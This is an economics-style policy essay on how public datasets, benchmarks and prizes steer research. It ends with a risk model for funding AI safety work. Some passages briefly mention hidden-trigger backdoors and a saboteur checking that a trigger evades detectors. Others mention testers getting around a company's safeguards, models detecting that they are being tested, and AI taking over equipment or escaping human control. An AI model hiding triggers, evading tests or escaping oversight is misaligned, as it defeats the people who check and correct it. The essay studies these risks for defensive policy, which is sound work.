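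Pooling can put unusual methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a new system returns 20 documents. The assessors have already judged ten of them relevant. Another six are relevant, but no earlier system returned them, so they are counted as irrelevant. The new system's true precision is 80%, but it scores 50%. Drawing the pool from many different systems reduces this problem. Voorhees argues in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* that no single organisation could build a test collection of the same quality, which is a good reason for a neutral public body to do it.

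Search effectiveness roughly doubled in TREC's first six years, according to NIST's *About TREC*. Researchers ran successive versions of one system, Cornell's SMART, on the same collections, so easier questions in later years cannot explain the gain. But SMART's developers might have made some of the same improvements without TREC.

### Three to five dollars for each dollar spent

NIST later hired a research institute, RTI International, to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe and colleagues, who did the work, found that researchers could not easily say what they would have spent without it. They therefore used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people directly how much they value something. Each respondent had to say whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to their organisation's research:

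amount = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the membership fee for the Linguistic Data Consortium, set at $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, R is the share of them whose work the respondent knew, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000) and X is the number of years they had used TREC. P started at 50%. If the respondent said yes, the question was repeated with a higher P, and if not, P was lowered.

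For a company with ten researchers, all known to the respondent, and five years of use, the opening amount would be ($200,000 + 10 × $146,000 × 0.5) × 5, or about $4.7 million. An opening amount that high might lead people to give higher answers than they otherwise would. The economists acknowledge that the opening amount can affect answers in such surveys and that they could not correct for this.

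The survey drew 404 responses, and the economists used the 93 from people at American organisations. With later years discounted at 7%, the benefits were $53.3 million and the costs $15.9 million, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.35. The ratio rose to 5.07 when the economists extended the results to organisations that had not replied, in proportion to their research spending.

Many respondents were enthusiastic about TREC. The economists recruited people partly through its mailing list, and 91 of the 93 respondents had used its test collections. However, the ratios leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but the economists considered this figure too uncertain to include. It also seems high, because Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told them that TREC had less influence on web search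 from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

Even an accurate ratio would be weak evidence of whether TREC changed the direction of research. If a company saved $1 million by not having to build its own test collection, then did the research it had already planned, the survey would count the full $1 million as a benefit even though TREC had not changed what the company studied. The economists saw it as an advantage of their method that respondents did not have to work out what they would have studied otherwise.

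Some evidence suggests that TREC changed what people worked on. Several company researchers said in interviews that they would probably have chosen different projects without it. The early search engine Inktomi used a formula from a TREC paper. Voorhees credits new TREC tasks with starting research areas, including video search and the search for evidence in lawsuits. But new tasks did not always attract interest. Among people who used the web search task, 74% called it very important to their research, compared with 16% for the task on spam.

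### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how funding affects the direction of research, though in medicine rather than AI. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites proposals on a topic it has chosen. Myers compared the wording of these invitations with scientists' earlier papers, then estimated how the similarity between them, the money on offer and the likely competition affected whether scientists applied.

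Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft, in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019) gives the example of switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, with the same laboratory animal and approach. It also gives the $1 million figure but describes it as an increase of about 65%, so the two accounts of the draft disagree on the proportion. The published abstract gives no amount and calls the funding "substantial".

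At $1 million per scientist, the about $55 million in NSF's safety program and Britain's Alignment Project would pay for 55 scientists to shift their research slightly for a year. The shift might not last. Dinerstein reports that many scientists went back to their main interests when the money ran out. However, Myers concludes that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

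Changing topic is probably cheaper in AI. A biologist may need new animals and equipment, while an AI group can often run its existing software on a new dataset within days. A public dataset also lowers the cost for every group at once. If it costs C and saves each of n groups an amount k, it is a cheaper way to attract them than separate grants when

C < nk

A $3 million dataset that saves each group $100,000 saves more than it costs if more than 30 groups use it. The sponsor has to predict how many will, which is difficult. TREC helped more than 300 organisations in its first 25 years, but IARPA's program on hidden triggers in AI models attracted fewer outside researchers than its organisers had hoped.

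### Open satellite images

Another group of economists studied what happened when a government made existing data cheaper. Landsat is an American satellite program that has photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 a private company ran it, charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing the images. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images with one another for free.

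Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles wide. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others, so cheaper access should have helped research on the well-photographed blocks most. They compared how much the number of publications about each kind of block grew after 1995.

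By this measure, better access roughly tripled the number of publications and raised the number of highly cited ones about sixfold. These multiples start from very low numbers, since an average block had only 0.15 publications a year. They are also relative to the poorly photographed blocks, so they would overstate the growth in research as a whole if some scientists moved from those blocks to the better photographed ones. However, Landsat publications grew faster than other research on the Earth and environment, so a general boom in the subject does not explain the result.

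The direction of research also changed. Scientists from poorer countries and lower-ranked universities gained most, and the newcomers tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics. Newcomers also benefited in business. In *The Private Impact of Public Data*, Nagaraj found that Landsat images nearly doubled the rate of major gold discoveries in a region and raised the share made by new companies from about 10% to 25%. Neither study concerns AI, but both suggest that open data can bring in people with different interests as well as help established groups.

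### When data narrows the search

But data can also discourage exploration. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how knowing about one fairly good option can keep people from finding a better one. The title refers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

A numerical example from their model shows how this happens. Five people each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone sees the results of the first round before choosing again. People who choose the same project each get its full value.

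If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people try different projects. Each person earns 3.6 on average in the first round (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15, in which case everyone can choose it in the second round. Over the two rounds, each person earns about 14.6 on average.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A person who chooses it twice earns 12. Someone who tries an unknown project first can expect 3.6, then 15 with a probability of 20% or a return to the safe 6 otherwise:

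3.6 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.4

Everyone takes the known project because 12 is more than 11.4, so nobody finds the best one. Each person ends up about 2.6 worse off than if they had known nothing. Trying an unknown project would have helped the others, but whoever tried it would have borne the risk.

The economists tested this idea with 180 participants in an online game in which players searched mountains for gems. When the game revealed a medium-value gem, groups earned 5% less and were 56% less likely to find the most valuable kind. The effect weakened when only three players could profit from the same mountain and disappeared when only one could.

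They found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A disease was 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough if scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 than if all the early genes had looked poor. The average delay was 2.8 years. Diseases with promising early results might differ in other ways, but the result held when the economists used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and tend to be examined first. Their measure of a gene's promise partly counts supporting sources, so it may reflect the gene's popularity as well as its importance.

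These findings are compatible with the Landsat results, because satellite images made many places easier to study without showing which was the best choice, while the early genetic results drew attention to particular genes. An AI benchmark can have both effects, since its data opens a task to newcomers while its leaderboard shows everyone which method is ahead. Copying that method is usually safer than trying a new one. DARPA's speech teams had to explain their methods to their rivals, which spread good ideas quickly but probably also encouraged copying. If the gem game results apply here, a prize that only one team can win might produce more varied attempts.

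### Historical prizes

The strongest historical evidence on prizes comes from English farming. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual competitions from 1839 to 1939. For part of that period, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so the timing of a category's prizes did not depend on how quickly the technology was already advancing.

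The prizes drew many more entrants and improved the quality of patents in the same period, especially under the rotation. Medals had more effect than money. Similarly, in 2006 at least one team planned to stay in DARPA's Urban Challenge for a trophy.

It is less clear whether the prizes created new inventive work or moved inventors from other subjects. The 2012 abstract of *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* attributes only part of the gain to redirection, while another version of the paper rules redirection out. A sponsor that wants more invention overall would prefer new work, but one trying to shift effort from attack to defence might be happy with redirection.

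*Prestige and Profit*, by the economic historian Zorina Khan, is more sceptical. It matches several thousand prizes offered by London's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850 with patent records. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas typically took out patents and ignored the prizes, partly because the society at first refused to reward patented inventions. Still, the pattern suggests that prizes have more influence over work with little market value, such as tools for volunteer programmers, than over products that companies already want to sell.

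### Studies of AI itself

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman measured the effect of government support on AI directly in their work on Chinese police data. Iori, Martinelli and Mina did the same for American patents in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects* (2021), which analysed 114,670 AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of them, and 3,597 acknowledged government funding.

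The economists traced whole chains of patent citations because counting only direct citations misses an invention's indirect influence. If patent C cites B and B cites A, A gets some credit for C. Government-funded patents had an unusually large influence on later AI patents, and patents owned by government bodies had the most. The effect was strongest in the early years and weakened as companies found their own reasons to invest.

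Agencies may have funded the topics that were most likely to succeed anyway. The economists tried to account for this by comparing similar patents and using a statistical method to separate cause from selection, and their main results held. But patents are a poor record of what public tests contribute, because a dataset such as Resource Management or TREC's document collection can influence thousands of researchers without appearing in a patent.

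Evidence from medicine suggests that public money steers research imprecisely. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, cites a study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues in which an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by companies. About half of these were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Such spillover is welcome in medicine, but in a dual-use field it could help the technology the sponsor wanted to outpace.

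Azoulay also wrote a 2019 paper with Erica Fuchs and others, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, on how DARPA and its imitators work. They argue that this model suits young technologies with much room to improve, in fields where companies and other funders leave good ideas undeveloped. That description fits speech recognition in 1986 better than large language models in 2026. The paper explains how the model works and why it is hard to evaluate, but does not estimate how much research DARPA has redirected.

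### Public and private budgets

The leading AI companies now operate on a far larger scale than any public test or prize. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. It spent even more and made an operating loss.

| Public money | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn as much |
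|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1991–2009 | $29 million | 4 hours |
| AI Cyber Challenge prizes, 2023–2025 | $29.5 million | 4 hours |
| NSF's safety program and the Alignment Project | About $55 million | 7 hours |
| Initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million | 16 hours |
| DARPA's budget for one year | More than $3 billion | 16 days |

*Calculated from Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026. TREC's cost is in 2009 dollars.*

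Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 30,000 times the AI Cyber Challenge's prizes, including the development money for finalists and small businesses. A government would have no realistic chance of changing which general abilities such companies pursue by outspending them. The patent study also suggests that public money plays a smaller role as private investment grows.

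But a few million dollars may still be a large share of all the money available for narrower aims, such as repairing volunteers' software or testing for hidden triggers. Total revenue is the wrong comparison for these aims because Anthropic spends most of its money on building and running general models.

A trusted test can also redirect money from outside its sponsor's budget. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year. Anthropic's current yearly revenue is about $68 billion. If a test with TREC's budget led the company to move 0.01% of that revenue to a neglected safety problem, it would redirect $6.8 million, more than four times the test's yearly cost. The gain would be smaller if the company took the money from other safety work.

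Government testers changed what developers built in 2025. For example, OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. That September, Anthropic said American and British government testers had found a way around its safeguards serious enough that it redesigned them instead of adding a patch. OpenAI also reported making changes after Britain's institute sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

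These examples support the case for public testing, but they did not depend on a published dataset or leaderboard. The testers had privileged access to the companies' systems and reported specific faults. Their work clearly changed the products, but there is less evidence that it changed the companies' research plans. The AgentHarm score xAI reported in 2025 is even weaker evidence, since a company can publish a score without doing anything to improve it.

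The clearest examples from 2026 come from outside AI safety. In one, IDEMIA improved its results on NIST's border photographs. The company would have worked on such photographs anyway, because border agencies are important customers, but the test gave it a public result to aim for. In South Korea, the rule that eliminated Naver Cloud from the national AI contest gave the remaining groups a strong reason to build their own components, because they stood to lose free computing power if they borrowed them.

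In each of these cases the company stood to gain from a good result or lose from a bad one, and could respond without giving up much revenue. If a test required a company to delay a profitable model for several months, complying would cost far more. Nothing in these examples suggests that a voluntary score would be enough to make a company do that.

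## When dataset funding can put safety ahead of risk

A program can change what researchers work on and still leave people less safe, because data that helps defenders may also help attackers. To judge such a program, a funder has to compare how much it speeds up protection with how much it speeds up the danger.

### The P minus D test

If public funding brings a protective technology forward by P months and the matching danger forward by D months, protection gains

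P − D

months. The matching danger is the threat that the technology is meant to counter.

Suppose a funder wants a tool that repairs software flaws. Without public money, the tool would be ready in month 36, but attackers' equally good tool for exploiting flaws would be ready in month 30. The funder publishes a dataset of flaws and their repairs, which brings the repair tool forward by ten months, to month 26, and the attack tool forward by two, to month 28. The repair tool is now ready two months before the attack tool instead of six months after it, a relative gain of eight months.

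If the dataset also contains a working attack for each flaw, the repair tool still arrives in month 26, but the attack tool arrives in month 16, 14 months early. P − D is then −4, and the attackers' lead grows from six months to ten. A funder that looked only at the repair tool would think both datasets equally successful.

A dataset can also increase D without directly helping attackers. If it makes AI more capable in general, many kinds of dangerous system may arrive sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

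The protection might have arrived without the funder. Let q be the chance that a company would have built the same repair tool by the same date. If the company would also have published the same data, the expected gain is (1 − q)(P − D). If it would have kept the data private, only the public program helps attackers, and the expected gain is

(1 − q)P − D

With a q of 60%, the dataset without attacks has an expected gain of 3.2 months if the company would have published and 2 months if not. With a q of 85%, the expected gain falls to 1.2 months if the company would have published and becomes a loss of 0.5 months if not. Even a program with little spillover can therefore do more harm than good if a company was about to solve the problem privately.

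### Foresight and timing

Differential technology development requires foreseeing a technology's effects and influencing its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that funders and regulators can sometimes do both. Their co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples in a book chapter on the same idea.

Effects are easier to foresee when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so people could anticipate the destructive power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built them. Gradual improvement also helps. As language models improved step by step, people could foresee that they would make new kinds of scam possible. If a technology spreads slowly, people can also watch what it does and respond, as they did by adding seat belts and airbags to cars.

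Sandberg also describes failures. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it in designing a stealth bomber. An agency that publishes a dataset because it looks harmless could make the same mistake.

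Funding can change when a technology arrives, but this is hard. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful example for an ordinary funder. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90%. Withholding money is less effective. A 1996 law barred US federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders and US states kept paying for it.

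*Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if people eventually invent every important technology, it still matters who invents each one, when, and in what context. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas if people had invented them before making long sea voyages.

### Conditions for a dataset

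Protection helps only if people use it. If u is the chance that they do, and a company would have kept its own data private, the expected gain is

u(1 − q)P − D

With a q of 60% and a u of 50%, the two-month gain from the dataset without attacks falls to zero.

This formula suggests five conditions for funding a protective dataset. Researchers must be able to measure the property they want to improve, or P will be small. The funder must be able to renew the test, because attackers change their methods and new models replace old ones. The work should be in a neglected area, which keeps q low, and it should add little to the danger, which keeps D low. Finally, someone must have a reason to use the result, which raises u.

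Measurement may become more important as AI systems do more AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. A good safety metric would give automated researchers a clearer target, though they might also game it.

| Program | Measurable | Neglected | Little spillover | Renewable | Used |
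|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes | Yes, in the 1980s | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | Yes | Partly | Partly | At high cost | Yes |
| Neglected languages | Yes | Yes, at first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Face recognition | Yes | Only equal accuracy across groups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber defence | Partly | For volunteers' software | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Hidden-trigger detection | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Hardly |

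*Judgements based on each program's results. The matching danger is surveillance for speech, languages and faces, military robots for driving, attacks on software for cyber defence, and better-hidden triggers for trigger detection.*

None of the six meets every condition. Speech and face recognition had many users, but these included governments that wanted to monitor people. Trigger detection has little spillover, although a saboteur could use a detector to check that a trigger escapes it. However, hardly any developers use the detectors, so getting them several years earlier may have protected almost nobody. Cyber defence comes closest to meeting the conditions, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

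### The case for speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help anyone attack, without giving central authorities more power. He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Soon after scientists identify the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. About 60% of people wear masks when the testers beep and stay at home if infected. These precautions and widespread air filtering stop the outbreak within two months.

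Buterin argues that slowing technology down would hold back something that has done people a great deal of good, and that an agreement to do so would be unstable because whoever secretly breaks it gets ahead. Funding defence requires less cooperation. Sandberg points out that a single willing funder can start a protective project even if all the others wrongly reject it. But a funder that misjudges the danger can also act alone, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous dataset once it is published.

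The "decentralized" part of d/acc rules out some programs that might pass the P minus D test. Better face recognition could help police catch criminals before the criminals learn to avoid cameras, but it would also give the government more power over everyone else. Buterin argues that central authorities can be dangerous too, so a public funder should ask who will control the protective technology.

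Funding for defensive research on AI has wide support. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries, including researchers, company staff and officials, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They asked for harder tests of AI's hacking ability, tools that favour defenders, faster repair of software flaws, better screening of DNA orders, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They also gave more weight than in 2025 to preparing society for attacks and accidents that prevention fails to stop.

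Many of these priorities suit shared datasets. However, the participants judged that the science of preventing AI-made images of child abuse was fairly mature, and that the main obstacles were a lack of common standards and adoption. In that field, another dataset might help less than requiring the use of existing tools. Many of the participants do safety research, so their list is not independent evidence that more funding would work.

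### Four objections

Some people doubt that anyone can reliably tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to attack first. Even vaccines could protect an army that was spreading a disease. Nielsen found that well-informed people often call such cases obvious but disagree about the answer.

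The best reply is that a dataset funder can usually ask a narrower question. Nielsen accepts that the answer is often clear for current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, and recommends regular, independent reviews for the rest. This reply works better for a trigger detector than for a large dataset on human proteins, because the protein data could be useful in ways nobody has imagined.

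Another worry is that companies will release safer systems sooner or use them more widely. If a safety method halves the accident rate of an AI agent but companies then deploy three times as many agents, accidents rise by half. The participants in Singapore presented faster adoption as a benefit because they saw doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of agents. Supporters can reply that people benefit from using the agents, and that companies already release many imperfect systems, for which a better method mainly reduces harm. But if poor safety is the main obstacle to releasing a dangerous system, a funder should count its earlier release as part of D.

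Rivals can also copy public research, so the country or company that pays for it may gain no advantage. Copying is usually good when the research is on safety methods, because an accident in one country can harm people in others. The participants in Singapore compared sharing these methods to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers.

Sharing safety methods may not stop a race, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop a technology. If the leader's capability goes beyond what is currently safe, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can develop the technology, it is still a possible equilibrium for both to race at full speed, meaning neither gains by slowing down alone. The result depends on the model's assumptions,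 but it is a good reason not to expect competitors to slow down because of safety research alone.

The last objection is that rules or legal liability would work better than datasets. Buterin takes this seriously. He finds the most convincing criticism of d/acc to be that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before defenders are ready. Other critics add that people dealt with problems such as smog only after years of damage, and that this approach fails if the first disaster is irreversible.

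Buterin supports legal liability for harm caused by AI, possibly extending to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If liability were not enough, he would next want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Sandberg's history of bans suggests that such controls tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority can enforce the rule. The largest AI models require a lot of equipment to train, but demand for them is enormous.

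Datasets can support such rules. A regulator that bars unsafe models needs a test for them, and a company that could be sued for a hacked server has a stronger reason to use publicly funded repair tools. Rules also have weaknesses. Buterin notes that a proposed California law applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Governments would also probably exempt their own armed forces. The objection is still strong for dangers that companies can create faster than anyone can build a defence, because funding a dataset does not require companies to wait.

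### A formal model of safety research

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, replaces the two arrival dates of the P minus D test with a danger that changes from month to month. A company divides its computing power among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. In simplified notation, the monthly danger is

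(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, k is the danger of each step to a more capable model, and speed is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each 0.69 added to it halves all later danger. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the period.

At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. If a public program adds 0.69 to S at the start, H halves and the probability falls to 50%. If the same knowledge arrives when capability is halfway to its endpoint, a quarter of the danger has already passed and the probability is about 58%. In this model, safety knowledge lowers the probability more if it arrives before most of the danger, which the P minus D test does not capture because it weights every month equally.

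Delaying the danger also has a drawback, because people spend longer exposed to the AI models already in use. Safety research can still continue during a pause in capability research, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes of a related model. Gan compares two sources of extra computing power for safety research: capability research and customers. In the main example, taking it from capability research reduces danger by 25% more, but taking it from customers would reduce danger more if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive. Extra months are most useful if researchers can learn enough in them.

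Gan also models spillover, in which computing power spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount spent on capability research. For one fixed division of computing power, this raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.05% to 58.68%. But because spillover also brings customers better services sooner, a regulator who knew about it could justify moving more computing power into safety, which would lower the probability by 5.44 percentage points. Not knowing how productive safety research is affects the best choice much less than not knowing about spillover. This is a good reason for a funder to investigate spillover early, although a dataset funder cannot redirect a company's computing power as Gan's regulator can.

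These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also tests lower values. The model includes one company, which obeys a regulator, and represents its rivals only by a 12-month limit on delay. It usually assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts. If the danger from using such AI continued at full strength, the same fixed division of computing power would leave the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

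The model is also hard to apply to a particular dataset. Gan measures safety knowledge by how much danger it removes, and no benchmark measures that. The policies Gan compares move roughly a tenth of a leading company's computing power into safety, far more than a dataset program could pay for.

### Choices for a funder

A funder first has to decide how early to act. Waiting makes the effects easier to foresee but reduces the head start that funding can give safety work. Sandbrink and colleagues argue in an early version of their paper that the approach can still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely, so a funder does not always have to predict effects years ahead. It could pay for a small dataset first and expand it once researchers have seen who uses it and for what.

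The funder can reduce D by choosing what to publish. In the software example, it could release the flaws and repairs but give the working attacks only to the people who run the tests. It could also require all entrants to start from the same openly available model and score them only on how much safer they make it. A company could not then win by building a larger model, and a small university group would have a better chance.

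To increase P, the funder could set aside part of the budget for new test data each year after the first release. Before the contest begins, it could also arrange for someone to use the result. For example, a government department could promise to buy any tool that meets a published standard, or the funder could hold back half of a prize until software maintainers have accepted the winner's fixes.

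Finally, the funder could ask people who will receive none of the money to estimate P, D and q before the program starts and revise their estimates every year. Nielsen suggests that prediction markets might help with such forecasts. The funder could publish the estimates and agree in advance to stop releasing data if D appears to exceed P. It would still need to watch what attackers do with the data it had already released.
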